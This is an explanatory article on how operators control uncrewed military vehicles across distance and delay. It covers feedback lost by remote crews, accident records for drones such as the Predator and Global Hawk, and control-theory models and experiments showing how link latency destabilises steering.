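# Human control of uninhabited military platforms: how separation in space and time changes the character of control

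## What it means to control a vehicle with nobody aboard

An uninhabited military platform, also called "unmanned" or "uncrewed", is a vehicle or weapon that carries no crew, whether on land, at sea or in the air. Its operator is the person who steers it from another place, watches over it and steps in now and then, or sets its task before it leaves. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, part of a NATO study of the human side of these vehicles, deny that "truly uninhabited systems" exist, because an operator always takes part in some fashion. Removing the crew changes which information reaches the operator, how old it is on arrival, and how late a new command can still make a difference.

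Remote control of vehicles is older than the aeroplane. In the 1870s John Louis Lay, John Ericsson and other inventors built prototype torpedoes that an operator could steer from a distance, and in 1877 Louis Brennan patented the first practical wire-guided torpedo. Nikola Tesla demonstrated a radio-controlled boat in 1898 and tried to sell the system to the United States military, which turned it down. Civilian engineers later did much of the groundwork, with remote manipulators for radioactive material from 1948 and the Soviet rover Lunokhod 1, which a team of five on Earth drove more than ten kilometres across the Moon after it landed in 1970. The American budget for military robotics grew from about $40 million to $750 million a year over the two decades before 2004, according to the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). Uncrewed systems now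 fight in the air, on land and at sea in Ukraine, as Molloy describes in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*. Control by cable has also returned. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%*. The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command late in 2027, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*.

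### The control loop

When a soldier drives a truck along a dirt road, the goal is to stay in the middle of the track. A small turn of the wheel to the left is a command, and the truck's swing to the left is its effect. The driver sees the verge slide across the windscreen, feels the sideways pull in the seat and hears gravel under the tyres. From this feedback, the driver can tell that the truck has gone too far left and eases the wheel back. This correction is a new command, which starts the cycle again.

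Control in this sense takes more than issuing commands. A driver who shuts their eyes can keep turning the wheel but can no longer respond to what happens on the road, and after a second or two the truck is out of control even though every part of it works.

Loops are also nested. The steering loop sits inside a slower one, in which the driver follows a route and turns off where a bridge is out. That loop sits inside an even slower one, in which a superior decides whether the truck should make the trip. Steering needs attention several times a second, while the decision about the trip can wait for minutes or hours.

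When the driver sits in a cabin ten kilometres away, the goal is still the driver's and the effect still happens at the truck, but everything between them has to be transmitted. A camera must capture the verge, a link must carry the picture and a screen must show it. The driver no longer feels the pull in the seat or hears the gravel unless an engineer has fitted sensors for them. The driver's commands must also be sent over a link to the truck.

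The link carries commands to the aircraft and pictures back to the pilot, and either half can fail alone. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view drones, small four-propeller aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the image from the forward camera. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver, which takes in the pilot's commands, or the video transmitter, which sends the picture back. If the receiver failed in flight, the pilot would still see the picture but could not control the aircraft, whereas if the transmitter failed, the pilot could still control the aircraft but could not see where it was going.

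### Distance and lateness

Separation in space means the operator and platform are in different places, so the operator perceives only what sensors and a link deliver. Separation in time is the delay between the platform encountering something and the operator learning of it, or between a command and its effect. Distance by itself causes little delay, but people tend to confuse the two kinds of separation because they often occur together.

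The fibre-optic drone best shows that an operator can be far from a vehicle and still see what is happening around it almost immediately. Video and commands travel along a hair-thin cable that unwinds as the drone flies, and the operator sees the surroundings in real time, as Braszko (2025) explains in *Fiber Optic Drones*. Light travels through glass at roughly 200,000 kilometres a second, so ten kilometres of cable add a delay of about a twentieth of a millisecond each way.

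A mine separates the person who lays it from its effect mainly in time, not space. That person may stand on the spot where it will go off, with a better view of the place than a camera would give. But the mine may go off weeks later, when what they saw is out of date, and they get no news from it in the meantime. They exercise almost all of whatever control they have in advance, by choosing the place, the type of fuse and perhaps a date after which the mine disarms itself.

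An aircraft flown over a satellite link is separated from its pilot in both space and time. The pilot may be on another continent, and the signal takes a noticeable time to get there and back.

### Teleoperation, supervision and release

An operator can work across such gaps by teleoperation or supervisory control. In teleoperation, the operator steers continuously from a distance and closes the innermost control loop by hand. In supervisory control, the operator sets tasks and intervenes at intervals, while the platform closes the faster loops itself. Under supervision, the platform may carry on until the operator sees a reason to step in, or it may carry out one instruction, report the result and wait for the next.

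The engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan introduced the second term in 1967. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995) records Sheridan's distinction between an operator continuously controlling every movement and a robot having partial autonomy. Usage varies, and the survey *Teleoperation, telerobotics and telepresence* counts supervision as a kind of teleoperation. The narrower sense of teleoperation, which excludes supervision, is more useful for discussing control because it distinguishes the control loops the operator closes from those the robot closes.

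Four arrangements cover most of the ground between steering by hand and having no contact at all.

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers it directly, within radio range, and sees little besides a single forward image. According to Jajcay, the cheap models had no compass, satellite navigation or inertial navigation, so the pilot relied on knowing the terrain and on a navigator who followed other reconnaissance and gave spoken directions. While the radio link holds, the pilot can change almost everything about the flight, or call it off. Jajcay puts the crew up to 10 kilometres from the drone, and Small Wars Journal (2026) places crews typically 10 to 15 kilometres behind their own forward troops. Over such distances the link often breaks when the drone descends and a hill or building comes between it and the pilot. Enemy jamming brought down a further 31 percent of the team's sorties.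 There is therefore no fixed point at which the pilot loses control, and the pilot learns that it has happened only when the picture disappears.

A pilot who flies a larger aircraft over a satellite link has more to look at: video, instrument readings, maps and reports from elsewhere. Draper and colleagues thought that a remote crew might in some cases have more information than a crew on board, but all of it arrives late. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and back down. The picture takes that long to reach the pilot and the response takes as long to return, so the total delay is about half a second, plus any delay from the equipment. An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second travels about 35 metres in that half second. The pilot can still change the course, height, camera aim or whole task, provided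 the change isn't needed sooner than half a second plus the pilot's reaction time. The autopilot has to handle anything that needs a faster response.

The best early figures on supervising a platform that navigates itself come from American experimental ground vehicles. At the workshop that the National Research Council summarised, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory reported on 600 kilometres of test runs. The vehicles drove themselves for 93 percent of the distance at one site and 96 percent in an urban area, but for only about 88 percent of the time. Human interventions lasted one to three minutes. If they made up the remaining 12 percent of the time, an hour of driving included about seven minutes of intervention, or between two and seven interventions. The gap between the distance and time percentages also suggests that the vehicles moved more slowly, or stood still, while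 a person sorted out the difficulty. These figures are two decades old and are a poor guide to what vehicles can do now, but they show how this kind of supervision works. Between interventions the supervisor may have only a position on a map and a status report, with pictures when the link and the supervisor's attention allow. The supervisor can change the route or destination, or order a stop, until the task ends or contact is lost. In practice the chance to intervene often ends sooner, because the supervisor first has to notice that something needs changing.

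In release without further contact, or fire-and-forget, the operator has only the information available at the moment of release. Until then the operator can still decide everything, including the destination, the timing and the conditions under which the weapon should do nothing, but afterwards cannot change any of it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control through decisions made before an engagement from a "finger on the button" that can still end one, and fire-and-forget offers only the former. The weapon may well have sensors and correct its own course, but that control loop no longer includes a person.

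The type of control can change during a single flight. According to Jajcay, when pilots expect to lose the signal near the ground, they climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia will carry it there. For those last seconds the teleoperated aircraft becomes a fire-and-forget weapon, so it is less precise against a target as small as a doorway.

### Stable, continuous, robust

Control can be good in one respect and poor in another, so ranking the arrangements from more control to less works badly. Three properties matter most, and none of them guarantees the others.

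Control is stable when corrections shrink deviations from what the operator intends. If a remote truck is one metre off its line and each correction halves the error, the truck is within 13 centimetres of the line after three corrections. But when a pilot flies by hand over a slow link, each correction is based on a picture that is already out of date, so an error of one metre to the left can become 1.2 metres to the right, then 1.4 metres to the left. The video may be flawless and uninterrupted throughout, so the pilot has continuous control, but that control is not stable.

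Continuity means that the operator's ability to observe and correct has no gaps long enough to matter. A ground vehicle that steers stably and responds perfectly while in contact may still pass behind a hill and lose contact for 20 seconds. At five metres a second, it covers 100 metres unobserved. Whether the gap matters depends on what lies in those 100 metres, so continuity depends on the vehicle's surroundings as well as its radio.

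Control is robust if it survives disturbance, failure, interference and situations nobody planned for. A fibre-optic drone gives its pilot a clear picture and a prompt response, and radio jamming does not affect the cable, but the pilot loses the connection if the cable breaks. Sources disagree about how often this happens. Jajcay, who had not flown such drones himself, warns that any obstacle can snag the cable, whereas Braszko writes that fast drones release it without tangling even in forests, though circling an object can break it. Since the cable protects against jamming but adds the risk of a break, calling control robust means little without specifying the disturbance.

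### What control is not

Soldiers also use the word "control" for a kind of authority. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Meaningful Human Command*, command consists of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, while control is authority over part of what subordinates do in carrying out orders. Either can exist with or without control in the engineering sense, the loop of commands and feedback. An underwater vehicle that has been out of contact since morning is still under somebody's command, though nobody can correct its course. An adversary who hacked into a vehicle could control it without any rightful command, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) considers this danger more serious when nobody is aboard to disable the system by hand.

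Autonomy is what a platform can do without an operator's input. Hepworth and colleagues note that the literature generally treats it as a spectrum. Williams and Scharre, in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO, treat it as a capability of a system that people set within organisations, policies and human control. Control is a relation between operator and platform, so more autonomy need not mean less control. An autopilot that keeps a satellite-linked aircraft level adds autonomy and improves the pilot's control. The sailor who laid an old contact mine has no control over it, even though the mine has almost no autonomy.

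The phrase "autonomous weapon" is a poor guide here. States have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on the subject within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. If so, an operator with a perfect link to a vehicle might still depend on a program in a command post to choose where to send it.

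Responsibility does not depend on the link to the vehicle. Draper and colleagues accept that people may delegate some responsibility for tasks to machines, but hold that authority and accountability for the delegation stay with humans. On that view, someone who releases a weapon they can never call back is accountable for the release, including the decision to give up later control. The dispute over "meaningful human control", a standard for weapons, is about how much control a person ought to keep.

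Whether a guided missile counts as a platform or a munition usually depends on whether it is built to return. The single-use drone fits this test poorly, because a pilot flies it like any small aircraft until it destroys itself. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* gives a better reason for the distinction, which is that a state can send a recoverable platform on patrol but not a missile. If the platform carried nuclear weapons, leaders who ordered the patrol would in effect have left the decision to start a nuclear war to some combination of remote links and onboard automation. That difference is serious, but it comes from the hours the platform spends away from any person, and a munition that circles for hours before it attacks raises the same difficulty. A gunner who steers a wire-guided missile until impact has more control over it than a navy has over a recoverable submarine drone that will not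 report until the next day.

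## Distance in space: which feedback the operator loses

A person aboard a vehicle receives much information that nobody planned to provide, while a remote operator receives only what engineers chose to measure, transmit and display. This is usually enough, because engineers know which readings a routine journey requires, but the missing information matters when something unexpected happens.

### What a person aboard can sense

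A pilot on board feels acceleration, tilt and turbulence through the inner ear and the pressure of the seat, without having to pay attention. On a remotely controlled aircraft, gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the same things, mostly to feed the autopilot, and the operator sees a drawn horizon and some numbers. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes an accident involving a Global Hawk, a large and highly automated reconnaissance aircraft. After it landed at an alternate airfield, its crew commanded it to taxi, not knowing that a software bug had put a taxi speed of 155 knots, nearly 290 kilometres an hour, into the mission plan. The aircraft accelerated until it could not make a turn, then ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed. A pilot on board would have felt it gather speed as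 if for take-off, and would probably have braked.

Aircrews often learn of engine trouble from sound and vibration. During a Coast Guard test of an uncrewed aircraft called the Altair, control passed to a second operator station where a fuel switch was out of position, and the engine stopped. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart the engine. Anyone on board would have noticed the silence at once, but a remote pilot has to see a reading fall on a display. Williams summarises an analysis of Predator mishaps by Anthony Tvaryanas, a US Air Force physician, who found that the armed reconnaissance aircraft's engine-speed display needed improvement and that its audible warnings were insufficient or absent.

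Vibration can also indicate ice on the wings, which a pilot aboard may be able to see as well. Even a little ice matters on a small aircraft. A tenth of an inch on the Navy's Pioneer is equivalent to an inch on a Boeing 747, according to a Pentagon report that Williams quotes. The Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, has no anti-icing equipment, according to a report on the British fleet by the aviation news outlet AIN (2014), and weather sometimes keeps it on the ground.

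Smell warns of leaking fuel and overheated wiring. Remote operators normally smell neither, and get a temperature reading or a fire warning only if the platform has a sensor for it.

The edges of the visual field detect movement better than detail, and the ground streaming past them gives a driver a sense of speed, drift and tilt. A second camera, a speed readout or a moving map can supply some of this information.

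Judging distance at close range depends partly on having two eyes and a head that moves, and a single fixed camera provides neither. The operator can still use shadows, familiar objects and the way near things shift against far ones as the vehicle moves. Altimeters and laser rangefinders measure distance more exactly than the eye can, as long as they work. In November 2000 a Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet when its radar altimeter read two feet, because ground handling had damaged its antennas. Anyone looking out of a window would have seen that the reading was wrong. On the command to land, the helicopter came down two feet, its control system registered a landing, and the engine shut off.

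A person aboard also knows which way the vehicle is facing, because they are facing the same way. The Army's Hunter and the Navy's Pioneer depended on an external pilot, who stood near the landing site and flew the aircraft by eye with a controller like those used for model aircraft. Left on the controller matched the pilot's own left while the aircraft flew away, but left and right were reversed when it came back to land. The external pilot could see the aircraft directly, but did not share its orientation as a pilot in the cockpit would. For operators who work from a screen, software can add orientation cues to the video. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reproduces a display that marks threats, landmarks and the runway on video from a simulated aircraft's swivelling camera.

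The operator also loses direct cues from other people. A driver in a convoy can see a soldier wave, hear a shout or notice that a street has emptied. A remote crew learns of such things second-hand, by radio or text, from people who are busy with something else. The crew members do have each other for company. A British Reaper crew consists of a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator, according to AIN.

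Operators take in nearly all these replacements by sight. In a NASA study, *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) call the effort of perceiving and identifying things perceptual load, and separate it from the effort of deciding and of responding. Turning a felt cue into a number adds to that load. A display could therefore show everything the operator would have felt on board and still leave them worse informed, because nobody can read thirty numbers at once. Tones, spoken warnings or a shaking control stick can convey some of this information through hearing and touch instead. Sound is most useful for warnings, because operators can hear it while looking at something else.

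### The narrow view and the narrow link

The Predator's pilot took off and landed using a forward-looking camera with a 30-degree field of view, whereas a person looking straight ahead sees about 200 degrees. At 100 metres, the camera shows a strip about 54 metres wide, and the pilot can't see a vehicle approaching from the side until it enters that strip. Zooming in narrows the view further. From six kilometres away, a camera set to a viewing angle of one degree shows about 105 metres of ground, enough for a house and its yard but not for the road that leads there. The operator can turn the camera, but sees only one direction at a time and has to remember what was in the others.

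The link limits how much a wider lens or more cameras can help. Bandwidth, the amount of information a link carries per second, varies greatly. Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues, in *Solutions for Scalable Situational Awareness in Remote Autonomous Systems*, mention dedicated links that carry up to six gigabits of sensor data a second. A platform far from any wi-fi or cellular network may have to depend on a satellite connection, which has a long range but is slower.

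A ground vehicle's radio might be able to spare three megabits a second for video. A picture 1,250 pixels wide and 800 high contains a million pixels. Uncompressed, at 24 bits a pixel and 30 frames a second, it needs 720 megabits a second, which is 240 times what the link can carry. If compression reduces the average to a tenth of a bit per pixel, the link can carry 30 million pixels a second, and the engineer has to decide how to use them. The table shows four options, with the pixels spread evenly across the viewing angle.

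| Arrangement | Frames per second | Width of a 25 cm rock at 100 m | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camera, 30 degrees | 30 | 6 pixels | Everything to the sides |
| One camera, 90 degrees, same picture size | 30 | 2 pixels | Detail |
| One camera, 90 degrees, picture three times as wide | 10 | 6 pixels | Smooth motion |
| Two cameras, 30 degrees each, front and rear | 15 each | 6 pixels | The sides, and some smoothness |

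An operator cannot tell a rock two pixels wide from a shadow. At ten frames a second the rock is clear enough, but a vehicle moving at ten metres a second travels a metre between frames. Video compression complicates this calculation because it mostly sends what has changed since the previous frame. With fewer frames, more changes from one to the next, so halving the frame rate saves less than half the data.

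Of these choices, frame rate has the clearest experimental answer. In *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, Chen and Thropp (2007) examined more than 50 studies of manual control, perception, behaviour and people's own impressions. They found strong support for a threshold of around 15 frames a second for many tasks. At around ten, performance was less impressive but still acceptable for many. On those figures, the operator in the example loses little by going from 30 frames a second to 15, which frees a large part of the link for a wider view or a second camera. Going down to ten would reduce performance more noticeably, but may still be worthwhile. The threshold summarises many tasks, however, and fast driving close to obstacles is probably among the more demanding.

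Engineers can also have software send the most important data first. Jagarlamudi and colleagues describe scheduling methods that do this, and note that they are generally designed for a particular bandwidth and adjust poorly when it fluctuates. Another difficulty is that the software, whatever rule it follows, decides what to leave out before the operator knows it was there.

### Accident records

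If the lost cues matter, their absence should contribute to accidents. Williams collected the available accident records for five American military aircraft from the Army, Navy and Air Force's safety centres and published summaries, and classified each accident by cause.

| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Most common human-factors problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | 32 | 15 (47%) | Landing by an external pilot (7) |
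| Shadow | 24 | 5 (21%) | None dominant |
| Pioneer | 239 | 68 (28%) | Landing (46) |
| Predator | 12 | 8 (67%) | Procedural errors (6) |
| Global Hawk | 3 | 1 (33%) | Mission planning |

These shares are all lower than the 70 to 80 percent that Williams cites for crewed aviation, but they do not show that remote crews make fewer errors. Uncrewed aircraft crashed much more often, and many of them were cheaply built and broke, so a smaller share of crashes can still mean more human errors per hour flown.

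The share of accidents attributed to each cause also depends heavily on who classifies them. FlightGlobal reported an Air Force study that attributed 12 of 15 Predator mishaps from 1997 to 2003 to mechanical error, and 12 of the 15 most expensive crashes from 2004 to 2006 to human factors. Williams's Predator cases date from December 1999 to December 2003, almost entirely within the study's first period, yet two thirds of them involve human factors. Part of the difference may be that Williams allowed an accident to count in more than one category. Many of the military records he used were also only one sentence long, and he relied partly on his own judgment to classify them.

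*Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008) bears more directly on feedback. Tvaryanas and Thompson examined 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005, 48 of them crew-related, using a statistical method that finds causes which tend to occur together. Two of the resulting patterns, which accounted for 57 percent of the crew-related mishaps (roughly 27 cases), were consistent with crews misreading their surroundings. Missing cues could explain this result, but so could bad displays, and the researchers traced most mishaps to organisational factors and the technological environment.

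None of these studies isolates distance from poor design. That would take an experiment in which one pilot flew from on board and another from the ground, both with the same displays, which accident files cannot provide. Some of the faults in Williams's account plainly have little to do with distance, since a badly designed cockpit could have had them too. The key presses that controlled the Predator's lights were almost the same as those that cut off its engine, and switching off the autopilot took four menus and about seven seconds.

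Other cases mix the two. After one Shadow was damaged in landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the aircraft never received it because its antenna was broken. The command stayed pending in the ground station. When the same station took over a second Shadow on its approach, that aircraft received the command and crashed. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, examines a 2006 crash in Arizona in which the displays failed first and then the transfer of controls between operators went wrong. A pilot aboard whose displays fail can still look out of the window, hear the engine and feel the aircraft's motion through the seat. Distance makes every display fault more serious, which is a large part of why the two cannot be separated in the records.

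The external pilots' landing errors are the clearest evidence that distance alone does harm, because these pilots were looking at the real aircraft. Civil records provide weaker evidence of the same effect. *Identifying Human Factor Causes of Remotely Piloted Aircraft System Safety Occurrences* (2025) covers 290 Australian reports from 2008 to 2019, 100 of which had human factors as a leading cause. Depth perception was among the largest contributors, and perception problems were more common than in other kinds of aviation. But investigators had looked into only ten of the 290 reports, and the rest were pilots' own accounts. Remote pilots also differ from airline and private pilots in more than their distance from the aircraft.

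### Feeling the detail of the battlefield

Accident records include only the losses of feedback that damage an aircraft. In the 2006 NATO study written with Draper and Reising, Taylor described British experience with the Predator and included the worry that remote crews do not feel the detail of the battlefield, a loss that accident records would miss. This worry is more interesting as a point about feedback than as one about courage or detachment, which is how people often take it. A crew can see one courtyard very clearly but have no sense of what is ordinary in that town, or of how badly the fight is going for the troops on the radio.

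Later British evidence suggests that remote crews are not simply detached. Peter Lee interviewed Royal Air Force Reaper crews and described a "distance paradox" in which they were further from their targets than at any time in the service's history, yet saw events on the ground in great detail. The philosopher and US Air Force pilot Joseph Chapa cites this in his chapter of McKay, Watson and Karlshøj-Pedersen (2021), *Remote Warfare*. Much may depend on crews' earlier flying experience, however. AIN reported in 2014 that most of the pilots and sensor operators of the RAF's 13 Squadron had already flown operationally in jets, helicopters or larger aircraft, but that two pilots had just arrived straight from flying training. Experienced aircrew can supply from memory some of what the screen leaves out, but it is less clear that people who have never flown an operation from inside an aircraft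 can do the same.

The remote crew's great advantage is time on the scene. The crew of a jet passing at 200 metres a second can usefully see a village for perhaps four kilometres of the jet's track, or 20 seconds. British Reapers typically stayed up for 16 hours. If half of that went on getting there and back, their crews could watch the village for eight hours, 1,440 times as long. But crew members spent two periods of two hours at the controls in each shift, so whatever the first crew learned about the village had to pass through several handovers.

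Crews do report using that time. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force colonel, interviewed more than a hundred Predator and Reaper crew members, and 22 described stopping or delaying a strike because something "did not feel right". All 22 believed that following the order without question would almost certainly have caused unintended damage or killed civilians. Chapa interviewed 31 Reaper crew and support staff in 2019 and heard similar stories. In one, a ground controller was under fire from about 75 metres away and read out his own side's position as the target. The crew compared the coordinates with what they could see and told him about the mistake. The controller had the bodily cues that the crew lacked, but being shot at can make other information harder to take in.

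These accounts describe successes and come from the people who achieved them. There is no matching list of occasions when something should have felt wrong but didn't, and Chapa presents his interviews as first-hand perspectives and draws no statistical conclusions from them. Still, the accounts are enough to refute the claim that a remote crew always knows less than people closer to the target.

One of Chapa's cases also shows a limit of the view from above. A pilot was flying an MC-12, a small crewed surveillance aircraft, over Afghanistan when analysts watching its video reported two people planting a bomb in a culvert. Others began to prepare an attack. The crew had doubts and delayed it several times, until the pair walked up to two adults. Next to the adults, the suspects were obviously children, who had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water flow.

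The pilot in that case was in the aircraft, 15,000 feet up. The sense of scale was missing because of the height and the camera, and would have been missing even if the crew had been on another continent. For this reason Chapa argues that a remote crew should be compared with the crew of an aircraft at a similar height. On that comparison the reply to Taylor's worry is strong, because a remote pilot loses the aircraft's motion and engine sound, neither of which helps to tell a child from an adult. Compared with a soldier in the street, both crews lose nearly all feedback. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition forces in Afghanistan, warned that people looking at a flat screen think they understand what is happening, when "you only know what you see in two dimensions".

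### Amount and kind

More bandwidth can carry more pixels, frames and camera feeds, but it cannot give the operator information that no sensor on the vehicle collects. When a Shadow came in to land, the people in its ground station could not see it and had no readings from its onboard sensors, so they waited for an observer outside to tell them it was down before they stopped the engine. A link a hundred times faster would not have helped. Even a drone on a fibre-optic cable, which has ample bandwidth, gives its pilot no sign of a gust or of burning insulation.

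The missing kinds of feedback often need little bandwidth. An accelerometer that measures three directions a hundred times a second, at 16 bits a reading, needs 4,800 bits a second, or less than 0.2 percent of the three-megabit link in the example above. Compressed sound from a microphone beside the engine might take one percent. With both signals sent in exchange for a slightly coarser picture, a remote crew could hear an engine stop or learn that a taxiing aircraft was speeding up.

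Sending information across the link is easier than presenting it in a form the operator can interpret. A number in the corner of a crowded screen is a poor substitute for feeling a push in the back, and an operator who has never felt that push may not know what the number means. For some kinds of feedback, such as the mood of a street, no sensor exists, so the operator has to ask somebody who is there.

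## Delay: how late and sparse feedback limits stable control

Even complete, sharp feedback can arrive too late to use. If video from a truck reaches its operator a second late, the operator steers by where the truck was a second ago. This hardly matters at walking pace, but when the vehicle needs quick corrections, the operator's own steering can become the main thing pushing it off course.

### How a correction enlarges an error

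Suppose a remotely driven truck is running parallel to its intended line, one metre to the left. Once a second the operator looks at the screen and orders a sideways correction equal to the error shown, and the truck completes it within the next second. If the picture is up to date, the truck returns to its line after one second and stays there.

If the picture on the screen is one second old, an operator who sees the truck a metre to the left of its line orders a metre to the right, which brings the truck onto the line. The screen still shows it a metre to the left, so the operator orders another metre to the right, and the truck ends up a metre off on the other side. By then the screen shows it on the line, so the operator does nothing for a second, then sees the new error, steers back and overshoots again because the picture is still late.

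The table follows the truck for three operators, all with the same late picture, who correct different shares of the error they see.

| Seconds | Corrects a quarter | Corrects all of it | Corrects 20 percent too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m left | 1.00 m left | 1.00 m left |
| 1 | 0.75 m left | on the line | 0.20 m right |
| 2 | 0.50 m left | 1.00 m right | 1.40 m right |
| 3 | 0.31 m left | 1.00 m right | 1.16 m right |
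| 4 | 0.19 m left | on the line | 0.52 m left |
| 5 | 0.11 m left | 1.00 m left | 1.91 m left |

If the picture were current, correcting 20 percent too much would be harmless, because a one-metre error would shrink to 20 centimetres and then to four. With the delayed picture, the same overcorrection nearly doubles the error in five seconds, although every order makes sense given what the screen shows. The cautious operator does get the truck back on course, but slowly.

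### The crossover model

The American engineer Duane McRuer found a compact way to describe a person steering a vehicle. Experienced pilots adapt to what they fly. They anticipate when the aircraft is sluggish and hold back when it is twitchy, so pilot and aircraft together behave much the same across many aircraft. McRuer's crossover model, which *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020) takes as its reference, describes the combination as

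K · exp(−sT) / s

This means that at every moment the vehicle moves back towards its line at a speed equal to K times its deviation T seconds earlier. K is the correction speed, in radians per second. If K is 0.5, a deviation of two metres produces a return at one metre a second. T is the total delay, which includes the operator's reaction time, the lag of nerves and muscles, and the link's delay in both directions.

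The loop is stable only while K·T stays below pi/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, the vehicle swings from side to side and back once every 4T seconds, so the picture is a quarter of a cycle late. As the vehicle crosses its line heading right, the screen shows it at its furthest left, and the operator is pushing hardest to the right. The vehicle therefore swings out as far as before. Above the limit, each swing is wider than the last.

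Engineers keep a reserve below the stability limit, called phase margin. A margin of 45 degrees, an eighth of a cycle, is a common choice, and it halves the permitted K·T to about 0.785. If the human delay is 0.25 seconds and there is no link delay, the usable correction speed is 0.785 divided by 0.25, or about 3.1 radians per second. Adding one second of link delay raises T to 1.25 seconds and cuts the usable speed to about 0.63 radians per second, a fifth of what it was.

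The model also gives the time a pilot takes to first bring an aircraft back to its line after a gust knocks it off. The distances in the table are based on an assumed landing speed of 40 metres a second.

| Link delay, both ways | Total delay | Usable correction speed | Time to regain the line | Distance flown meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 s | 3.1 rad/s | 0.6 s | 23 m |
| 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1.6 rad/s | 1.2 s | 46 m |
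| 0.5 s | 0.75 s | 1.0 rad/s | 1.7 s | 69 m |
| 1 s | 1.25 s | 0.63 rad/s | 2.9 s | 116 m |

An aircraft that sinks at two metres a second covers the last six metres of height in three seconds. With a one-second link delay, the pilot has no time to correct for a gust that strikes in those six metres. Without link delay, this is true only of gusts in roughly the last metre. At cruising height, a three-second drift is not dangerous, so the pilot can correct as gently as the delay requires.

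Habit can also make control unstable. A pilot who learned on an aircraft that responds promptly, and who still corrects at 3.1 radians a second, reaches the limit of stability with only a quarter of a second of link delay. The trip through a geostationary satellite and back adds half a second.

A low frame rate also adds delay. According to MacKenzie and Ware's *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), if a computer draws ten frames a second and shows each one only when it is finished, the middle of a frame's display comes at least 150 milliseconds after the movement it shows. At 30 frames a second, the same arithmetic gives 50 milliseconds. Dropping from 30 frames a second to ten to save bandwidth therefore makes the operator's picture a tenth of a second older, which in the model reduces the usable correction speed by more than a quarter.

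The crossover model is an idealisation. It treats one deviation at a time and assumes that the operator keeps steering continuously however late the picture is, but people don't.

### What people do when feedback is late

MacKenzie and Ware measured how short delays affect speed and accuracy in pointing with a mouse. Eight people, all used to a mouse, moved a cursor onto targets of four widths at three distances while the software delayed the cursor's response by 8.3, 25, 75 or 225 milliseconds. Each person made 1,344 movements, including practice. Going from 8.3 to 25 milliseconds made little difference. The average movement took 911 milliseconds at the shortest delay, 1,059 at a delay of 75 milliseconds and 1,493 at 225. The share of misses rose from 3.6 percent at the shortest delay to 11.3 percent at the longest.

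So an extra 217 milliseconds of lag added 582 milliseconds to each movement. The explanation that MacKenzie and Ware favour is that people home in on a target through a series of smaller moves and pay for the lag at each of them. A small or distant target takes more of these moves. Their formula, in milliseconds, is

movement time = 230 + (169 + lag) × difficulty

where difficulty, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of distance divided by width, plus one inside the logarithm. It accounted for 93.5 percent of the variation in movement times. A rival formula that simply added a fixed cost for lag managed 89.8 percent, so the case for multiplying is good but not overwhelming. For a hard target of seven bits, a lag of half a second raises the predicted time from 1.4 seconds to about 4.9. (The paper prints 5.9, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.) Half a second is also well outside the range they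 tested.

In *Reaching for objects in VR displays*, Ware and Balakrishnan found the same multiplying effect when people reached for virtual objects with a tracked hand. Lag in tracking the hand was critical, but lag in tracking the head, which set the viewpoint, mattered relatively little. If that carries over to vehicles, an operator can tolerate a camera that turns late better than a vehicle that turns late. Neither experiment involved a vehicle, and reaching a stationary target on a screen is easier than landing in a crosswind.

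Longer delays change how people work. In the early 1960s, Sheridan and Ferrell had people pick up a small block with a simple remote hand that could move in two directions and grip. They could see the hand clearly, but it responded after a delay of 0, 1.0, 2.1 or 3.2 seconds. The operators adopted a strategy Ferrell called "move and wait", in which they made a movement without feedback, stopped until they saw its result, and then made the next one. In further experiments, published in 1965, Ferrell found that continuous movement breaks down at even shorter delays, with 0.3 seconds enough to disrupt hand-eye coordination.

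When an operator moves, then waits to see the result before moving again, the time a task takes is predictable. To a close approximation, each pause adds the delay plus a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds. A job that takes ten seconds without delay and needs five pauses takes about 27 seconds when the delay is 3.2 seconds. The work is much slower, but control stays stable because the operator sees the effect of each correction before making another.

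In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a master's thesis that Sheridan supervised, James Black (1970) tested whether this held for a more capable machine, a manipulator with six directions of movement that copied the operator's arm and hand. Black delayed the video by running one tape through two recorders, with the recording and playback heads 26.25 inches apart. The tape moved at 7.5 inches a second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. To keep the operator from seeing the manipulator or hearing its motors before the delayed picture arrived, Black hung drapes around the booth and played white noise into the headphones.

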